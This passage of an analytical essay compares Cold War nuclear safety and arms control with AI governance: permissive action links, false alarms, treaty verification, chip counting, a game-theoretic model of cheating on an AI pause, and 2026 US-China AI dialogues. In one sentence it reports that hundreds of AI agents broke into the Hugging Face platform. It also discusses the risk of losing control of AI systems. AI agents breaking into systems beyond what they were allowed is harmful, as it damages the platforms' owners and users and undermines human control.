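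Much of the military resisted putting coded locks on nuclear weapons. Commanders feared that a lock would jam or that the code would fail to arrive during an attack, and they disliked losing independence. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The locks' inventors first called them "prescribed action links" but renamed them "permissive action links", partly because the new name sounded less restrictive.

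The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains Kennedy's order and the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Give the United States the control that its laws and politics required.
3. Stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis or a battle.
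4. Make a stolen weapon useless.

Wiesner thought that existing equipment would guard against a deranged individual and discourage unauthorised firing, but that a stolen weapon would be fully protected only if it destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. In response to the military's worry about readiness, he noted that headquarters could restore the old level at any time by releasing the codes to units in the field. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered nearly all American nuclear weapons in or assigned to NATO in Europe, with a target date of August 1964. The following March, the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority.

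Progress elsewhere was slower. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on a lock for the main land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready. Bruce Blair (2015), a researcher and former launch officer, claims that until 1977 the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force has told Congress that this is false. Bellovin (2004) objects in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair confuses permissive action links with other controls, though this objection concerns the device's name more than the code. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s, when the rivalry was over.

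The locks may also have encouraged risk-taking. Once the locks were on the way, Kennedy could resume sending weapons to Europe, and the number there rose to about 7,300 by 1971. Each weapon was harder to misuse, but there were more of them to guard and move, and more that could be dropped by accident.

The United States wanted Moscow to have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan and said he hoped the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. The motive was selfish, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans and a lock would not help the Soviet Union win a war. The Soviet Union did develop locks, but it had its own reasons, and it is hard to say how much the speech contributed. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders, unlike American presidents, refused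 to let generals launch nuclear weapons on their own authority under any conditions, because the Soviet political system depended on control from the top. This created a different danger, because a strike on Moscow might leave nobody able to order retaliation. They therefore built a partly automatic system for retaliating, known as the "dead hand". They also followed the Americans in preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land.

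RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for helping a competitor make its AI safer. It warns that technical help might also advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests sharing ways to manage risks or report incidents instead. This problem is greater for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, whereas a lock did not increase a warhead's explosive power.

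### The Cuban crisis

In September 1961 McNamara said on television that the United States would use nuclear weapons over Berlin if it had to. He also boasted that the American stockpile was several times the Soviet one (Leitenberg 1995, *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*). According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, such threats were a normal part of superpower crises at the time and became much rarer later. A year after McNamara's interview, Nikita Khrushchev was secretly moving missiles to Cuba, partly to offset Soviet weakness in missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil.

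When Kennedy announced a naval blockade in October 1962, the American bomber force went to the highest alert short of war. People far below the two leaders caused much of what then went wrong. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to bring it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles.

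Also that day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Other accounts differ about how close the captain came to firing. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might well have used against an invasion.

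The leaders stopped the escalation by choosing not to use the pretexts they had. Kennedy didn't retaliate for the lost U-2, although his advisers had planned to attack the missile site responsible. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both men had come to fear they were losing control of events. Their restraint supports the idea that mutual vulnerability makes leaders careful, but it would have come too late if the torpedo had already sunk an American ship. The two governments set up a hotline the next year.

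### Two false alarms and an exercise

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario was mistakenly running on the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

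The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and reasoned that a real attack would not begin with five missiles. His decision may not have prevented a nuclear war, though some accounts credit him with doing so. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars, which would have shown an empty sky. But we can't be sure how they would have reacted in those few minutes if he had told them the attack was real.

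Plans to launch on warning made both alarms more dangerous. National Security Archive (2019) documents that William Odom, a general who advised the White House in the late 1970s, recommended dropping the option, partly because explosions from a hasty American strike could destroy American missiles arriving later. His superiors ignored the recommendation.

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders raised the readiness of some air units in East Germany and Poland and apparently loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert. He acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets were.

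Historians still disagree about how worried Soviet leaders were. A 1990 review for the White House concluded that the danger had been serious, but CIA analysts in 1984 had judged that Soviet leaders did not really expect an attack. Some historians who have worked in Eastern European archives agree with the CIA. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015) quotes a Soviet general, Matvei Burlakov, who said in 2005 that the plan in those years was to strike first once tension began to rise in a crisis. Burlakov was recalling a war plan years later, and his account doesn't show that the political leaders were about to carry it out. If he remembered correctly, though, an exercise that looked like preparation for war risked provoking a Soviet first strike.

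### Sagan's argument from organisations

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who debated Sagan for years, held that deterrence makes nuclear weapons fairly safe. He argued that all leaders can see that a nuclear war would ruin them, so they will take great care to avoid one and to keep their weapons under control.

Sagan replied that large organisations, not leaders, handle the weapons, and that the people in them also care about readiness, budgets, promotion and avoiding blame. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he compared two theories of how such organisations cope with hazardous technology. One holds that they can be extremely reliable if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, predicts that any system with many hidden interactions and little slack will eventually have serious accidents. Sagan found that the nuclear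 record fitted Perrow's theory better. People hid mistakes or blamed the lowest-ranking person involved, so their organisations learned less than they could have.

Backups also created new hazards. The bomber that crashed at Thule belonged to a patrol that watched over the missile warning station there. If the station lost contact, the crew could report whether an attack or a broken cable was responsible. But if the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, it could have destroyed the station and looked like an attack.

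Sagan's critics reasonably point out that no weapon exploded by accident, no false alarm led to war, and a near miss can be a sign that the safeguards worked. This argument fits the 1979 false alarm well, since officers had other sensors and checked them, but it fits Goldsboro badly because a single vulnerable switch is a weak safeguard. The Cuban crisis also gives some support to Waltz's view, since fear made both leaders give way, but his view accounts less well for the submarine, whose captain couldn't reach Moscow.

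If Sagan is right, accidents would happen even without a rival. In 2007, when no other power could match the United States, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. False alarms also continued after the Cold War. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russian radar operators enough for Boris Yeltsin's aides to open his nuclear briefcase. But relations were good, and Yeltsin had little reason to believe he was under attack. The rivalry mattered most for what a mistake could lead to, because the same warning in September 1983 would have reached leaders who half expected war.

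### What survival can tell us

From the first Soviet test to the end of the Soviet Union, the two powers went 42 years without a nuclear war. It is tempting to conclude that the risk must have been low. If the risk was the same every year, the chance of getting through the whole period would have been:

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
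| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% |

Survival is strong evidence against a 10 per cent annual risk of nuclear war, but it barely helps us choose between smaller figures such as 0.1 and 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 69 per cent. That leaves almost one chance in three that the risk was 2 per cent a year, which would have made war more likely than not over the whole period.

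The real risk of war also varied over time. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, a couple of weeks in 1962 were more dangerous than decades of ordinary years, and we can learn little from the quiet years about the next crisis.

If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the years without war as evidence that the risk was low. The problem is only partial for the Cold War, because a war in 1962 would have left many people alive, but it would be complete for a catastrophe that caused human extinction.

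Near misses can add information about the risk of war, since there are more of them than wars. But to estimate a probability from them, we would need to know how many more things would have had to go wrong each time to cause a war, and the Hudson Institute notes that past false alarms aren't always easy to interpret. Secrecy makes this harder, because we know far more about American incidents than Soviet ones.

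In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers found that they couldn't calculate how unsafe any weapon in the American stockpile would be in certain kinds of accident. Senior officials had to decide how much to spend on safety. Because no weapon had ever gone off by accident, they decided that it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. But thirty years without an accidental explosion couldn't show that they had met their own target, a risk of one in a million per year. Even if the risk had been a thousand times higher, there would still have been a 97 per cent chance of no such explosion in that time.

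## How rivals agreed on limits, and whether AI limits could be verified

The United States and the Soviet Union began signing nuclear agreements within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis and continued until the Soviet Union dissolved. Neither government trusted the other's word, so they mostly limited things they could check. What they did not limit included things they could not check and weapons that one side wanted to keep.

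| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | No need to check | Everything |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Air filters, satellites and other remote sensors | Underground tests |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites with 100 interceptors each (one site from 1974) | Satellites and radar | Air defences and laboratory research |
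| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Satellites and radar | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, abolished | Satellites, exchanged data and inspectors | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers a side, counted as carrying 6,000 warheads | All of these, plus data from missile tests | Stored warheads and short-range weapons |

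The two governments set up the hotline, a teletype link, because letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. The test ban followed two months later. Negotiators had discussed banning every test, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union, which saw inspection as spying, would accept only two or three. So the negotiators banned only the tests that sensors outside the country could detect. The United States then conducted more tests underground than it had conducted in total before the treaty.

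By 1972 the two sides could count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that treaties from SALT I onwards allow this kind of monitoring and forbid either side to interfere with it. But satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the Americans had proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with inspections that they expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, which would have let it continue testing. The Americans had already tested theirs, so each proposal favored the side that made it, and SALT I did not limit multiple warheads.

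This gap damaged crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires them all destroys only half of the other side's missiles. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Both countries fitted multiple warheads to their missiles during the 1970s, and by 1980 each had far more long-range warheads than when it signed SALT I.

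Under the INF Treaty, inspectors entered missile bases and factories. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, accepted inspections that his predecessors had rejected. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles between them, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years. Banning a whole class of missile made verification easier, because finding even one would prove a violation. START, which only capped numbers, needed more elaborate rules. Each type of missile counted as carrying a set number of warheads, and inspectors could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, which stayed under covers.

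### Why enemies signed

Fear of another crisis like Cuba gave both governments a reason to talk, but they had been afraid before 1962 too. Rough equality also mattered, because according to Ferguson the Soviet Union wasn't ready to discuss limits on its long-range forces until it had caught up. The ABM Treaty appealed to both sides because each would have built more missiles to get through the other's defences.

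Perhaps most importantly, neither side could have won a war by cheating a little. Each had hundreds of missiles hidden in submarines, so fifty extra missiles in a forest would have changed very little. The Soviet Union did cheat, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty didn't allow one. American satellites found it in 1983. The treaty survived because the radar didn't threaten the American ability to retaliate and the two sides had plenty of time to argue about it.

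A ban on biological weapons, which both countries signed in 1972, went much worse. It had no verification system, and the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of people. The West learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Verifying limits on AI research would probably be more like inspecting biological laboratories than counting missile silos.

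Confidence-building measures require less than any of these treaties except the hotline agreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, separates them from arms control partly because they come with no enforcement or verification. They can therefore survive when arms control doesn't. The US and Soviet navies signed an agreement in 1972 to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers kept meeting under it after the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in 1983.

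### What inspectors could count

The physical parts of AI are the easiest to count. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so their production records would give inspectors a starting total. Large data centres need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so they are hard to hide from satellites. A training run for a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and inspectors inside a data centre could check its records. From outside, though, the building looks the same whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions, do safety research or train a more dangerous model.

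Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on counting chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it as a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each government declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and nobody trains models anywhere else. Research also becomes transparent, because a limit on chips would leave algorithms unrestricted, much as SALT I left warheads unrestricted. For example, if better algorithms doubled what a chip could do every year, a fixed stock of chips could do eight times as much after three years.

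Algorithms are much harder to monitor. A study by Peter Barnett looked at the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips for about half of them. Eight chips fit in one server, and Scher, who cites the study, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

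However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. To find out whether an idea improves a frontier model, researchers have to test it with much more computing power, which is easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to push the frontier forward, so inspectors would know roughly whom to watch. But AI systems are starting to do research themselves, and they are much easier to copy and hide than people, so this advantage may not last.

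Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on some kinds of AI research, and many of them rely on people more than machines. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as an American securities regulator does with 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects, and offer asylum to their families. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done in American nuclear power plants since 1978. International inspectors could demand to search a suspicious site at short notice. The treaty against chemical weapons gives its members the right to demand such a search, but none has ever used it.

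Most of these methods would work best on companies that have declared themselves and generally obey the law. A government running a secret project could keep its scientists away from inspectors and punish anyone who talked. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because companies and investors would obey it, but he calls the figure speculative. Even if it is right, the remaining effort might be concentrated in the state most determined to cheat.

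### The secrets that inspection exposes

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think the main obstacle to verifying AI limits is that inspections would reveal too much else. Nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of the economy, so inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But the same AI model might be used to plan deliveries for a supermarket and attacks for an air force. To check how a model was being used, inspectors would need to see its code, data and uses, which would also expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, because governments won't accept the inspections that would make an agreement trustworthy.

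Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the superpowers launched nuclear missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos for protection while the space rockets stayed above ground, so anyone with a satellite could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would create such differences on purpose. Its members would put military AI on distinct hardware, build digital watermarks into it and submit to audits. Companies might join to get access to government contracts and to markets that the cartel controlled.

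A watermark would help honest governments reassure each other, but a government that wanted to hide a military system would leave the watermark out. Auditors would then have to search civilian systems for unmarked weapons, which brings back the problem of secrets. The scheme would also do little to prevent loss of control, since a company could build an uncontrollable system with no military purpose. Vaynman and Volpe admit that no such agreement would hold if the first state to reach AGI gained a massive advantage, so their cartel is most plausible if winning the race matters less than many people fear.

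Software might reduce the problem. Scher describes AI systems that would read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether the company broke the rules. But both governments would have to trust the system and be sure the company had shown it everything.

The American think tank NIPP (2026) rejects negotiated limits on AI. It claims that China would ignore any limits it signed, as the Soviet Union and interwar Germany did, and gain ground while others slowed down. It also argues that methods for counting and capping weapons do not suit AI, because AI competition depends on a country's whole industrial base, including its "compute, fabs, talent, energy". This objection is stronger for talent than for chips and chip factories, which can be counted. The Soviet comparison is also only partly right, since the Soviet Union made the cuts required by the INF Treaty in front of American inspectors.

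### Why an agreement might run out of time

American officials who assessed START in 1989 asked whether they would catch the Soviet Union cheating, whether the cheating would matter, and whether the United States could respond in time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model of how much time a government would have to respond if a rival secretly broke a pause in AI development.

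In the model, a leader and a follower both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs twelve months to catch up, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. The leader therefore has up to twelve months to find out and restart.

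But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, the speed of research at a given level of AI doubles every year. A follower that waits before cheating has more chips by then, so it catches up faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

A government won't cheat if it is likely enough to be caught in time. Gan gives each country 2.5 points for a pause that both respect, 3.2 for cheating that the rival doesn't answer, and 1.0 for a race. A country that cheats and is caught in time also gets 1.0. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points, the same as respecting the pause. The less time the follower needs to catch up, the harder inspectors have to look to keep the chance at 32 per cent, and the added inspection makes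 the pause worth less.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the pause is worth less than the 1.0 points that each country expects from a race, so neither would continue it. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never start the pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would become more valuable and could last until month 25.5.

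An agreement is harder to keep between rivals that are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the basic price. If the two were also equal in capability, an agreement could last about a year when winning required a twelve-month lead, but couldn't start at all when six months were enough. This matters for bipolar competition because nearly level rivals have the strongest reason to fear each other's secret projects.

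This seems to contradict the experience of 1972, when equality helped. The difference is that a few more missiles gave neither superpower any way to stop the other from retaliating, whereas Gan assumes that overtaking the rival is valuable even briefly. In the main version of the model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. If only the final level counts, the follower gains little by cheating, and timing matters much less.

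The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose as illustrations. He also tries the much higher risks of the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. With those numbers, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The model also leaves out the drawback of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe stress most, which is that it can expose secrets.

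Faster growth in computing power shifts the date of the limit more than most other changes do. If computing power doubles every three months, the limit comes at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. This growth is a fixed input to the model, but an agreement could slow it by limiting how many new chips each country installs. Chips are also among the easiest things to count, so limiting them is probably the most practical way to make a pause last longer.

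### The American and Chinese steps of autumn 2026

The United States and China have not yet agreed to anything that ambitious. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan recounts that the Americans proposed a dialogue in which the two governments could warn each other about AI incidents affecting national security.

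After the summit each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI, Announce Creation Of Nuclear-Hotline-Style* (2026) quotes both. The White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence", announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese text called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the exchange "in November 2026". Both texts mention a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting adds that AI must stay under human control.

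Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told the US government broadcaster VOA that he expects one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. That summer, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before they tell the other side. They may also hesitate to describe an accident in useful detail, because that could reveal what their systems can do.

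Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the two had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

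Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target would violate the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one. Even a precise agreement would be difficult to verify, because a foreign government can't see whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation or just approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

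Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate regulation. Trump gave no details, and he repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the summit, his government had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips.

It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue held its promised exchange. News reports from the days after Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but mention no session of the dialogue. The two countries' armed forces did meet, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. The newspaper also says that the two sides will write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability",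 but it doesn't mention AI in connection with the plan.

By Lonergan's test, the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures. They do not limit chips or training runs, and neither side can check what the other chooses not to report. They most resemble the 1963 hotline. The first limits on missiles came nine years later, and the hotline probably did less to bring about those limits than satellites and Soviet parity did.

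Ferguson argues that China shouldn't wait for parity before agreeing to limits, because being behind leaves it vulnerable to an American attack. He also thinks the United States should offer limits, since a frightened China might act first, for example by seizing Taiwan and its chip factories. But Stalin was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and he built a bomb instead of accepting the Baruch Plan.

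### Two parties, many or one

Two governments can agree more easily than many can. Five parties form ten pairs in which someone may cheat, while two form only one. Gan cites earlier research that found rivals cooperate more readily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. The superpowers settled SALT, INF and START between themselves, and each could tell who had broken a promise.

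But their treaties didn't bind anyone else. France and China refused to join the test ban and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of violations but also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. Vaynman and Volpe think an agreement between two states wouldn't be enough for AI, because other states and private companies also have significant capabilities. Ferguson is more hopeful. He wants the United States and China to use their shared lead to stop the spread of powerful hacking models, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons from the late 1960s.

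A single AI superpower would have less reason to agree to limits. In Gan's model, the two countries pay for inspections because both would be worse off in a race, and a state without a serious rival isn't in a race. It could slow down by itself if it feared losing control of its systems. Even the leader in the model, with a lead of only six months, can pause alone for a year before the follower overtakes it. The superpower might still accept some limits to stop weaker states from starting secret projects, or to protect itself in case it later lost its lead.

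The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear tests when it was the only superpower. It stopped exploding nuclear weapons in 1992, but in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have made the halt permanent. Senators had several objections, including doubts about whether other countries would comply. The United States was willing to stop testing without promising never to resume. A superpower that paused its AI development without such a promise could resume whenever it liked, and other countries might not find out until later.

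## Whether one power or two makes for peace

No government stands above the great powers to make them keep their agreements or stop them from fighting. International relations theorists call this condition anarchy. They have argued for decades about how many great powers make it least dangerous, and some have tested parts of the argument against lists of past wars and crises.

### Waltz's case for two

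Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan about nuclear safety, made the best-known case for two powers, but he was comparing two with several, not with one. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he begins by arguing that a superpower can restrain its allies because it needs them less than they need it. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956 without American approval, the United States could refuse to support them because its safety didn't depend on theirs. In 1914, by contrast, Germany couldn't do without Austria-Hungary, so it had to follow when Austria-Hungary marched.

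Two powers also know whom to watch. When several states face a possible aggressor, each can hope that another will deal with it, and the aggressor can hope that they won't unite. According to Waltz, German leaders counted on such disunity before both world wars. When there are only two powers, neither can leave the other for someone else to deal with. Two powers therefore tend to err by overreacting, whereas several tend to err by miscalculating. Waltz thinks overreaction is the lesser evil, because at worst it wastes money on unneeded arms and perhaps leads to limited wars.

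Korea and Vietnam were limited wars in this sense, and each killed more than a million people. The argument is also weaker for AI than for missiles. An unneeded missile can sit in its silo for thirty years, but a company or an army that rushes to finish an AI system will probably use it. Overreacting to a rival's supposed progress could do far more harm than wasting money if it means cutting safety work.

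Waltz adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had little to quarrel about economically, since they hardly traded with each other. The United States and China trade a great deal and often argue about it, so his point doesn't apply to them.

Waltz thought that having two powers was not enough to explain the long peace. Athens and Sparta dominated Greece, and Rome and Carthage dominated the western Mediterranean, yet both pairs fought ruinous wars. He attributed much of the peace to nuclear weapons, which he thought reduced the probability of major war between their owners almost to zero. A state with conventional forces has to keep comparing its strength with its rival's. A state with nuclear weapons can stop once it has a second-strike capability, since more warheads add nothing to deterrence. Waltz had to turn to causes within the two countries to explain why they kept building.

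Gorbachev wound down the Cold War while there were still two powers, although Waltz had expected it to last as long as the two-power structure did. The choices of particular leaders can therefore matter more than Waltz's theory allows.

### Wohlforth's case for one

In the 1990s many scholars expected American dominance to be brief and troubled. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that it would be durable and peaceful. He reasoned that states often fight over who will lead, and a large enough lead settles that question. No other state can follow a policy that depends on beating the leader in a war, so none has much reason to try. The leader can also keep the peace among the others, because everyone knows that the side it backs in a quarrel will win. Most states will therefore prefer to join it.

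Wohlforth's forecast that American dominance would last has held up only moderately well. He thought that for many decades no state would be able to take on the United States in any of the underlying elements of power. Adjusted for prices in each country, China's economy overtook the American one in under two decades, although the United States still leads in wealth per person and in its ability to fight far from home. His forecast of peace has held up better for great powers, which have not fought each other since he made it.

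Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs. The peace he describes therefore depends on the leading state choosing to stay involved, which a large lead doesn't guarantee.

### Why a dominant power still fights

The United States fought often after 1991, and Monteiro argues in *Unrest Assured* that American dominance was one of the causes. He agrees with Wohlforth that a world with one great power can't have a war between great powers. But he divides the other states into major powers, which can deter the leader, and minor powers, which can't. He counts every other nuclear state as a major power, even North Korea.

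In a one-power world, a minor power on bad terms with the leader has no other superpower to ask for protection. It can give in and trust the leader's goodwill, or it can try to protect itself, most reliably with nuclear weapons. The leader doesn't want it to have them, because it could never again coerce a minor power that did. The leader may therefore attack before the weapons are ready, which gives other unprotected states another reason to want their own.

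A minor power can also misjudge how much the leader will tolerate. Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would let it. After Iraq lost the war, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." If the leader withdraws from world affairs instead, Monteiro expects fewer wars of this kind but more wars among the other states, including major powers.

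Monteiro counts wars between states from 1816 to 2011, using the Correlates of War list, a standard dataset. The last row of the table shows his totals divided by calendar years.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years that a great power spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great power per year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
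| New wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The 59 per cent figure covers only one country over 22 years, and Afghanistan alone accounts for 11 of its 13 years at war. The two-power figure of 16 per cent is an average of the United States, which fought for about 13 years in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union, which hardly appears on this list. The American share of years at war rose from about 30 per cent to 59 per cent, a much smaller increase than comparing 59 per cent with the two-power average suggests. Counting by calendar year also changes the order, so that the age of several powers has the most wars, as well as by far the deadliest, and the age of two powers has the fewest.

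Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory, and he doesn't claim to rank the three systems. His mechanism may still apply to AI. He assumes that some states can always deter the leader. If AI let the United States find Russian and Chinese submarines or intercept their missiles, Russia and China would become minor powers in his sense, with the same reasons to panic that Iraq and North Korea had.

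### Promises that a rising state can't make

Waltz compares a world of two great powers with a world of several, and Monteiro explicitly leaves out how a world gains or loses its single great power. Neither describes a shift from two powers to one. To explain that shift, we need a theory of what happens when one side is falling behind.

War is destructive, so two sensible governments should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail, according to Fearon (1995) in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that each side has secrets and reasons to bluff. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan had better intelligence and knew its chances were better than the Russians believed. It couldn't prove this without revealing how it planned to win. A government with a secret AI breakthrough might have the same difficulty.

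Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a good settlement exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. Suppose two countries dispute a region that will earn $100 billion in each of the next two decades. One country is declining and would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 per cent chance ten years from now. The winner keeps the region, and a war at either time costs each side $20 billion.

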